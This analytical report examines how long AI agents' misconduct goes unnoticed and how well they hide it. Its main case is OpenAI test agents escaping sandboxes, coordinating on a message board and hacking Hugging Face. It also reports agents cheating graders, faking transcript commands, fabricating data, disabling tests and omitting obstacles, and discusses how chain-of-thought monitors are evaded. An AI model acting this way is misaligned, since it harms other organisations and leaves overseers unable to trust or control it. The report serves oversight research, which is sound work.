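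These findings show that a falsehood can survive for a long time while the evidence against it is plainly visible. No people took part in these runs, and a human reviewer might have used that evidence. The findings can't show how often contradictions expose a falsehood, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any in which an agent spotted a contradiction and recovered. A language model annotated the runs, and the paper reports no check of how well its annotations agree with human ones.

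Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to fixing it. In 34 of the failed runs, an agent or the surrounding system responded to a problem, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

Finding the source is also difficult. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading language models to find the first mistake in failed runs. On the software and terminal tasks, none of them identified the exact step in more than a third of the runs, although the better ones often came within three steps. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

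Restoring an earlier version often isn't enough either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that returning the agent to its state just before the first fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it.

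## How long has misconduct by agents gone unnoticed, and what exposed it?

In the best-documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI took nine days to work out that its agents were responsible. Agents at OpenAI had been overstepping their limits since May. For most of that time, someone at the company had already seen a warning sign, so a lack of checks explains only part of the delay. The agents were exposed mainly by the disruption they caused. Misconduct that causes less disruption may well go unnoticed for longer, and undiscovered cases don't appear in any measurement.

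### The warnings before the break-in

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security holes, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could download software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network that ran on a product called Artifactory.

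Most public information about the early warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but they looked only at the agents' behaviour and almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of OpenAI's own investigation (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Readers therefore depend on OpenAI and the advisers it hired to learn what its staff noticed in May and June.

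According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to Artifactory on 20 April. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that needed documents from the internet. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to get online by breaking into Artifactory. It failed but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed for its task. More agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory turned into a message board. The agents could use it without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

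By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. At about that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it, but agents kept using Artifactory this way for another forty days. The leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't grasped the importance of the message board in early July, so it would be more accurate to say that one team knew in late May than to treat this as proof that OpenAI knew, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* does.

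Those forty days mattered because OpenAI was still training new models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 11 June, about two weeks after the team's observation, OpenAI began training a new model to be highly persistent. The model had access to Artifactory and to earlier agents' messages there, and it later carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found afterwards that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels and probing their surroundings, so it was reinforcing behavior that people at the company had already seen and could have stopped.

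On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the staff may have thought that signs of hacking were normal in a test that asked agents to hack.

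The run continued until the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. An alert the next day brought responders back, and this time they found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store with the known routes closed and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker.

OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and they started a new message board that afternoon. Over the following days, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They suspected that Hugging Face held material related to their tests, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into its systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI didn't notice, although about 1,200 agents sent some 70,000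 messages on the board in the week of the attack and about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security data. A combination of these warnings revealed the attack.

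Hugging Face gave no exact date for the discovery, but it took at most about 58 hours from the first data leak. Its servers began leaking internal data at 4:38 UTC on 11 July, according to OpenAI's timeline. The agents' last action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut their network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze. Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI, but the agents also worked quickly, and the timeline records about 12,700 actions over those three days.

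Hugging Face might have been even faster. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but according to noze, their alerts weren't given a high enough priority, and nobody put together a full picture during the attack. Presumably the security team cut the agents off before it understood everything they had done. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the one path that worked.

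Automated reviewers were also needed to work out what had happened, because reconstructing some 17,600 actions by hand was impractical. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but the company didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

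Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Agents therefore had time to do serious damage even after an alert had reached people.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two because it had been broken into. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

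Reuters had reported much of this before either company published a full timeline, in an article that The Straits Times ran as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Relying largely on unnamed sources, Reuters said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, at least a week after the first signs of trouble. Hugging Face had by then called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't respond when Reuters asked her to describe them.

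OpenAI's own report later confirmed the main point, but the two accounts differ on some dates. Reuters reported that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, while OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. This may be one of the inaccuracies the spokeswoman had in mind, but it hardly affects the delay, because OpenAI wasn't asking about its own agents on 17 July. Reuters also dated the agents' attempt to escape to around 9 July, a day later than OpenAI does, so the delay is slightly longer by OpenAI's dates.

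Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up. This is the most direct testimony that review was thin, but it is about OpenAI's general practices and doesn't establish how closely anyone was watching these particular runs.

### Discovery and disclosure

How long misconduct went unnoticed depends on when the count starts and ends. OpenAI took nine days to notice the Hugging Face break-in, counting from when agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, or twelve, counting from when the agents got back onto the internet. Forlini's "week" is counted from the end of the attack. The date of discovery is also easy to confuse with the date of public disclosure.

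| Episode | Start | First signal | Discovery | Discoverer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in Artifactory | 12 May | About 26 May | About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | 5 August |
| Administrator access to Artifactory | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | 5 August |
| Hugging Face break-in, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July |
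| Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July | 16 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 21 July |

A team at OpenAI noticed the message board after about two weeks, but the public learned of it only after twelve. An estimate of the time to discovery based on news reports would therefore be about six times too long. OpenAI announced what it knew about the break-in itself within a day.

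For some other cases, the date of disclosure gives only an upper limit on how long the misconduct went unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems in tests before release. On 30 July, Anthropic announced break-ins at three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. The announcement came three to four months after the earliest of these, but the detection delay must have been shorter, since Anthropic had to find the break-ins before announcing them.

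Companies can also decide not to disclose misconduct. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. But The Next Web points out that this duty applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the hacking. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what it did.

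### Not looking, not recognising and not acting

Misconduct can continue because nobody looks at the evidence, because someone looks but doesn't recognise the problem, or because someone recognises it but doesn't stop it. All three happened at OpenAI, but too little review is to blame only for the first.

Nobody seems to have been watching the message board during its first two weeks, or when agents started a new one on 8 July. OpenAI did use automated monitors to read agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons about its task. But it had concentrated them on the coding agents its staff used, rather than on training and evaluation runs. OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

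That is plausible, because the agents reasoned quite openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made this estimate after the fact, when it knew what to look for and had become better at recognising this behaviour.

Responders examined Artifactory on 5 and 6 July and found the unauthorised account and several changes that agents had made. They fixed the security holes they found. But the leaders responsible didn't realise that agents in separate runs were helping each other, so they treated the episode as a compromised server and restarted the evaluations. The detection rate was too low in this case, at least for the most important part of the problem.

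OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July may be another example. An autonomous system of agents had attacked Hugging Face, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI's own agents had taken over an internal server. The connection looks obvious in hindsight, but Hugging Face's announcement contained nothing that pointed to OpenAI, and the people who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known about the server.

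The clearest failures to act came around 26 May and on 27 June. The responders on 27 June already knew that the agents had a message board, yet a week later its existence wasn't apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. More frequent checks would have helped little unless the results reached someone who would stop the run. In the formula for the average delay, a warning that nobody acts on counts as a miss. For example, if reviewers check every ten actions and catch half of the problems, but act on only a third of those they catch, a problem lasts 55 actions on average, instead of 15 if they acted on every problem they caught.

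OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in 69 days after the first note on the message board. That time divides roughly as follows.

| Period | Days | What was happening at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May to 26 May | 14 | Nobody appears to have noticed the message board |
| 26 May to 5 July | 40 | Some staff had seen signs, but agents carried on |
| 5 July to 8 July | 3 | Responders closed the known routes |
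| 8 July to 19 July | 11 | Nobody noticed that agents had found new routes |
| 19 July to 20 July | 1 | Responders stopped the runs and found the link |

For more than half of the time, someone had already seen a sign of the misconduct but no one had shut the agents out. That share is only a rough guide to blame. OpenAI dates the team's observation only to "around the same time" as 26 May, and the team saw just some of what the agents were doing. Agents also did by far the most damage during the 11 days in July. But the July misconduct might never have happened if someone had stopped the agents in May or June, before the new model had learned from them.

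Forlini concludes from OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring was inadequate, which is fair for July. In June, however, the monitoring tool raised an alert within about a day, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and people let the run continue. People might have done the same after an earlier alert in July.

OpenAI's new procedure deals with this more directly by requiring staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a good reason to let the run continue, rather than to stop it. The rule could become less effective, however, if most alerts turn out to be false, because responders may get used to dismissing them, much as users get used to clicking "approve".

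### Why quiet misconduct would last longer

In most cases, the agents went beyond what anyone had authorised but did not give people a false account of what they had done. They left messages in a shared store, where anyone at OpenAI who looked could have found them. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to fool the program that scored their tests. We can therefore infer little from the delay about how long a skilled deceiver could escape notice.

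It also tells us little about covert falsehoods, because the agents were caught doing things that security tools can detect or that someone will notice when a service stops working. They scanned a network, crashed a server, used stolen credentials and broke into a company with its own security team. When the agent in the online shop falsely reports that all tests pass, none of this happens. Covert falsehoods of this kind probably last longer than the overreach in the table, at least until they do visible damage.

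OpenAI found something closer to a covert falsehood while investigating the break-in. During training, it had asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got hold of the original and submitted an exact copy, and the training process rewarded it. A person who saw only the submission would have thought the agent had done the work.

OpenAI discovered this when it reviewed the agents' reasoning in old training runs. The same kind of review showed that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the July models. The evidence was already in the records, but OpenAI searched them this thoroughly only after a break-in at another company. If the agents had cheated just as often but never crashed a server or attacked anyone, OpenAI might not have found out.

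### Cases that nobody has found

The table only includes delays from cases that someone discovered, and undiscovered cases are likely to last longest. No public list can avoid this selection effect, including METR's catalogue of agent incidents.

The average delay among discovered cases can be far shorter than the true average, even if people eventually discover every case. Suppose cases of misconduct begin at a steady rate over six months and people take six months on average to discover each one, with the same chance of discovery each day. At the end of the six months, people would have discovered only about 37% of the cases. The average delay among those would be about 51 days, less than a third of the true average, because the cases that take longer to discover would mostly still be undiscovered.

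Waiting longer would correct this error, but it wouldn't help with misconduct that never comes to light. A hidden falsehood in a report that nobody uses again may leave no trace except in a log, and companies don't keep every log forever.

Some quick discoveries are missing from the public record too. A company that notices an agent overstepping its limits and stops it within ten minutes has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it. Public cases therefore tend to be ones that lasted long enough to do harm. So nine days could be longer than the typical delay at OpenAI, even though the slowest cases there may have lasted far longer.

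The timing of announcements also suggests that companies find more misconduct when they look for it. Anthropic and Meta both reported break-ins by their own models in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. They may have already known about these break-ins, or they may have found them by going back through old records once they had a reason to.

To get a less biased figure, a company could choose old runs at random, have people read them in full, and record how long each problem had gone unnoticed. Reviewers would still miss some problems, but the sample wouldn't depend on which agents had crashed a server. OpenAI has searched the records of millions of runs and published how the rate of some kinds of misconduct changed during training, but not how long each case had gone unnoticed before the search.

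## How often do agents hide what they did, and how well?

Agents often cheat or misreport their work when a task is too hard for them, but they do so much less often in everyday coding. They usually hide this badly, so a person who opened the records would probably find out. But tests in late 2026 suggest that OpenAI's newest models are getting better at keeping evidence out of their written reasoning, which automated monitors rely on.

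How often agents deceive people depends on their skill at hiding what they did, their inclination to give a false account when the truth would count against them, and their opportunity. Opportunity covers circumstances such as how many of their tasks they can't do honestly, what they can access and how closely anyone looks at their work.

Suppose one agent gives 20 false reports in every hundred, and a careful reviewer catches 95% of them. A second agent gives only 2 but hides them better, so the reviewer catches half. Each agent gets one false report past the reviewer. But a user who never checks would believe all 20 from the first agent and both from the second.

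### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR catalogues incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. It listed 44 in June 2026, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that number after the attack on Hugging Face.

Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of AI models. METR had found more than a hundred solutions that involved cheating, and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Anthropic's system cards (reports developers publish on their tests of a new model) contained 21 of these, and an OpenAI blog post contained the other 3. Companies that took part in METR's risk assessment shared the last two incidents anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

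METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight is required. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed the incidents within each tier, for example by how hard a deception would be to discover reliably. At least 21 of the incidents involved models from Anthropic, which also makes Claude, so a grader from another company would have been better.

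In 25 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In 5, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case "if applied".

METR selected the incidents and doesn't count the runs in which agents behaved well, so 25 out of 44 isn't the rate at which agents deceive people. Thirteen incidents involved one model, Claude Mythos Preview, but that may only be because Anthropic published more about it. The 5 incidents that could have survived closer review are evidence that some agents can hide what they did skillfully, but they don't show how common this is. METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't report much more severe incidents.

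### What the deception looks like

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from secureainow, describes an ordinary case in which an agent made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as evidence that it had completed its task. This goes further than the false test report in the online shop, because the screenshot might satisfy a user who wanted more than the agent's word. But a user who tried the app, rather than relying on evidence the agent had chosen, would presumably have found out.

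Another agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem. It then widened its confidence interval, the range in which it claimed the answer probably lay, so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". This is much harder to catch, because the submission contains a correct answer with a believable range, and a reviewer would have to read the record of the run to learn that the agent had seen the answer. Intent is usually hard to establish, but here secureainow reports that an analysis of the model's internal activity found patterns related to "avoiding suspicion".

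80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a model that gave up on a very hard cryptographic puzzle and tried to trick the program that checked its answer. It designed the trick to delete itself in case anyone inspected the files. A reviewer who had only the finished files might have found nothing, but Anthropic could still see the clean-up commands. An agent can therefore remove evidence from the work it hands over but leave evidence in its log, which most users never read.

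### How readily agents cheat

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises what METR learned about motive for its Frontier Risk Report, agents routinely deceived or overreached to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. The usual motive seems to be getting credit for the task, and 80,000 Hours points out that training strengthens this motive whenever a model cheats without the developer noticing.

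According to secureainow, 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR presents its figure as a minimum because it can count only the cheating it found. The figure mainly measures how inclined agents are to cheat, but it also depends on how many tasks they can solve honestly. If agents attempted 100 tasks, solved 42 honestly and cheated successfully on 8, cheating would account for 16% of the 50 apparent successes. If the tasks were harder and agents solved only 12 honestly, the same 8 cheating runs would make up 40%. So a rise in this percentage wouldn't necessarily mean agents had become more inclined to cheat.

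Agents also cheat more when a task is harder. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which 80,000 Hours quotes, reports that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model and 10% for the one before that.

An impossible task is a good test of how inclined a model is to lie, because the testers know in advance that any claim of success is false, so a model can't lower its score by hiding the lie better. But the test only measures how often a model lies when it can't succeed honestly, a situation that is rare in ordinary work. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, particularly since the rate fell before it rose.

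*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* provides the best figures for ordinary work. It examined 8,600 records of real coding work from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from the researchers' own organisation. In 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent severely oversold its success, for example by declaring unfinished work done or hiding ongoing errors. In 1.9% of them, it severely weakened monitoring or review without permission, much as the shop's agent did when it switched off the refund test.

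At 1.8%, a developer who ran ten sessions a week would encounter a severe case of overselling about every five or six weeks. The rate depends on both the agents' inclination to oversell and the opportunities that people's requests gave them. It also excludes any false claim that looked true in the record.

Two newer tests compare how readily models take shortcuts. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers tactics such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The security company Gray Swan's test measures how often models pursue a higher score instead of doing the task, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

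| Model | Cheating on CheatBench | Score-chasing in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Not given | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 4.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39% | Not given |
| Grok (xAI) | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini (Google) | 75% | 62.8% |

The Gray Swan figures are for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the CheatBench figures may be for other versions. The differences between companies are very large, and some highly capable models cheat the least, so the inclination to cheat doesn't simply rise with ability. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work sometimes reduces cheating.

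These are tests of cheating, but an agent can misreport its work without cheating. It might attempt every part of a task honestly, fail at one, and leave the failure out of its summary.

### How well they hide it

The Frontier Risk Report judged agents' skill by whether they could keep a rogue deployment going, which is a demanding standard. In early 2026, METR thought agents might start a small one but couldn't hide a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

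David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model, and he disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Anthropic's best internal models showed much less judgement, scoring near chance when they had to tell 16 effective strategies for defeating the monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. Agents also made obvious mistakes, such as giving incoherent justifications.

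Rein had an advantage over agents because nobody was monitoring his notes. METR says that monitors who read his notes and brainstorming would have caught him almost immediately. The most advanced models had to reason in writing to do hard tasks, so monitors could often read their plans. Companies were therefore relying on both agents' poor judgement and their readable reasoning.

A false report is much easier to hide than a rogue deployment. To hide a rogue deployment, an agent has to keep its story consistent across logs, bills and login credentials for days, while a false summary may only have to fool a busy developer who reads it once. So agents that fail METR's test could still mislead users often.

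In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) wrote in October that current AIs were still "relatively bad at concealing their misbehavior from human reviewers." He noted that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and logs. In one case, an agent at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

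This evidence helps only if agents can't tamper with it. Greenblatt had already reported in August that some agents' records in the Hugging Face incident were unreliable. Rein wants companies to treat anything an agent writes as untrusted, and to give the systems that record and display it the same protection as other critical security systems.

Rein's assessment can cover only incidents that people discovered. To measure skill at concealment more directly, developers can tell a model to hide something and see whether their monitors catch it.

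### Reasoning that gives less away

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the model's chain of thought. According to The Stack, Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor would need. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute.

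According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, most of these findings came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitor. They therefore measure how well Astra can evade it, not how likely it is to try. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. If both results are right, the newer model misbehaves less often but could hide its misbehavior better.

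The distinction isn't completely clear-cut. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a test in which telling the model about a monitor, without asking it to hide anything, could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. But OpenAI had seen no sign that Astra was concealing a second meaning within ordinary-looking reasoning.

Reviewers can still catch a false report when the agent's reasoning is hard to read, if other evidence contradicts it. If the shop's agent had written nothing about the refund test, "1 skipped" would still have been in the test output. Readable reasoning matters more when an agent changes the work itself to hide what it did. If the agent had rewritten the test to pass whatever the code did, a line of reasoning about making the test pass might have been the quickest way to discover it.

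The system card for the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, contains the finding closest to a covert falsehood. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that both were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The quoted passage gives no rate, so the increase could be small. But GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest rate of score-chasing in Gray Swan's comparison, so a model that rarely chases its score can still report its work less candidly than its predecessor.

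GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters, but accepts that for now, monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models from "very low" to "low", ITmedia reports. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5 had misled evaluators or users about the quality and completeness of its work in controlled tests meant to bring out dangerous tendencies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these may be stronger than the company believes. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2, according to thezvi's *Fable and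 Mythos 5.2*.

Outside scrutiny of that judgement has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

The best independent comparison across companies is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which predates GPT-6 Astra and relied partly on models' reasoning being easy to monitor. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of several companies in late 2026, but in October its *Featured Research* still listed only the first report. The high-access assessment behind METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered only Anthropic.

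### When a better score could mean better hiding

Testers may detect less dishonesty because models have become more honest or because they have become better at hiding it. Suppose a model misreports 10 tasks in 100 and testers catch 8. If its successor misreports just as often but testers catch only 2, it will appear to misreport only a quarter as often. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* similarly argues that some behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

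Impossible tasks avoid this problem because the testers know the truth, but they don't help if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic has said that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

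### Why counts of incidents mislead

According to Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’*, the Center for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, collected nearly 700 cases of apparent scheming by AI systems from users' posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The rate of reports rose almost fivefold over that period. In one case, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard and invented data to make the claim look true.

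The increase is weak evidence that agents have become more deceptive. If twice as many people had used agents and each had been two and a half times as likely to post about a bad experience, reports would have risen fivefold even if the agents hadn't changed. The reports also cover only deceptions that users notice. The dashboard's owner, for example, kept looking and could see that the fault was still there.

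Companies' disclosures have a similar problem. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. All six came from training or evaluation in the previous six months, according to *Avslöjandet* (Colliander, 2026). When it published them, OpenAI also introduced a framework for reporting such cases, so the public count may well rise because the company discloses more.

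Better searches also find more incidents. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents* reports that a model monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents found every incident that staff had reported, as well as others they had missed. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the most common problems.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cyber evaluations and found the three break-ins it announced in July. In August, the company found a fourth break-in, from January, in a set of records the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

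That is fairly reassuring about break-ins, because an agent can hardly reach another company's systems without leaving an address in its log. But a search like this can't find false reports, because they leave no such marker.

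## Does thinner review or better deception add more to the risk?

Thinner review probably adds more to everyday losses, because most of the misconduct found so far would have been obvious to anyone who read the records carefully. Better concealment may matter more for rare catastrophes, since an agent would probably have to evade a determined search to cause one. Any exact split is guesswork for now, because nobody has measured the inputs and each cause makes the other worse.

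### The case for thin review

An agent doesn't need to hide actions that people would overlook anyway. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped only 13.6% of undisguised dangerous commands. Perfect concealment would have raised the share that got through from 86.4% to 100%, a relative increase of about 16%. Testers who caught nine in ten would have cut it to 10%. On these figures, closer attention from testers could have reduced the share far more than better concealment could have increased it.

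The falsehoods in real work are often crude too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that had to interview its user about a product and record the user's decisions. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each one and saved these decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The empty answers were still in the log, and the user, who had never seen a question, asked where the decisions had come from. In another session, an agent turned off type checking, which catches a common kind of bug, across two directories. Its reasoning showed that it did this to get rid of the errors quickly.

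Neither these sessions nor METR's catalogue can show that well-hidden falsehoods are rare. The researchers found even lies by omission hard to spot, and the catalogue contains only incidents that somebody caught.

The attack on Hugging Face more directly supports the view that thin review is the larger contributor to the risk. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher and one of the three outside investigators, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that the person who launched the agents "wasn't paying a bunch of attention". The agents didn't alert anyone either. In about 1,200 transcripts, the investigators found only half a dozen points at which an agent considered notifying a human, and each time it decided not to. One reasoned that there was no user to notify, although by then the agents had enough internet access to send an email.

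Several writers responded to the attack by calling for more human oversight. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, wants outside auditors to watch all of AI companies' internal deployments. Linch also wants mandatory logs for untested models, so that companies can catch incidents right after they occur instead of days or weeks later. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Fortune (2026) that companies' internal use of unreleased systems is an "enormous blind spot" in policy. She points out that the public knows about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it.

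Neither writer claims that thin review matters more than skill at deception. Their proposals would also do little about the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June but didn't act on.

### The case for better concealment

The argument based on the 13.6% figure holds for a single check but not for many. Reviewers with a 13.6% chance of catching a falsehood at each check will probably catch it within ten checks, while reviewers with no chance will never catch it.

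A falsehood that reviewers are unlikely to catch can last a long time. If they check every hundred actions and have a 1% chance of catching it each time, it lasts 9,950 actions on average. Checking ten times as often cuts this to 995, still more than six times as long as a falsehood with a 50% chance of being caught at each check would last under the original schedule.

Cotra's account of the Hugging Face attack explains why such falsehoods might become common. Within four hours of setting up their message board, the agents had a cheat that would have worked on every task. They then spent days trying to hide it because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, though OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. More than a dozen agents helped develop a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. The investigators found this trick in at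 least 96 transcripts.

The agents put almost none of this effort into fooling people. Cotra finds that comforting, but she doesn't expect it to last. The agents had learned about the scorer from the benchmark's published paper. She thinks that if the paper had said people read the transcripts, the agents would probably have tried just as hard to deceive those people. They might have read staff messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, limited their network traffic or tampered with monitoring tools. She doesn't think any of this is obviously harder than what they did, and says agents "don't necessarily need more capabilities" to do it.

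If Cotra is right, concealment could improve suddenly. A company might see several generations of agents that hide things clumsily and then, without any jump in ability, get one that uses its existing skills to deceive the staff. There was already a hint of this in the attack, when one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face in a form that a person might review and gave it an innocent-looking description.

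Cotra couldn't test this prediction about what the agents would have done, because OpenAI had shut down the main model involved. Fooling people may be harder than fooling a scorer, since the agents could read the scorer's published designs but would have had to guess how a particular person checks. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about faking commands, so they disguised only part of the record.

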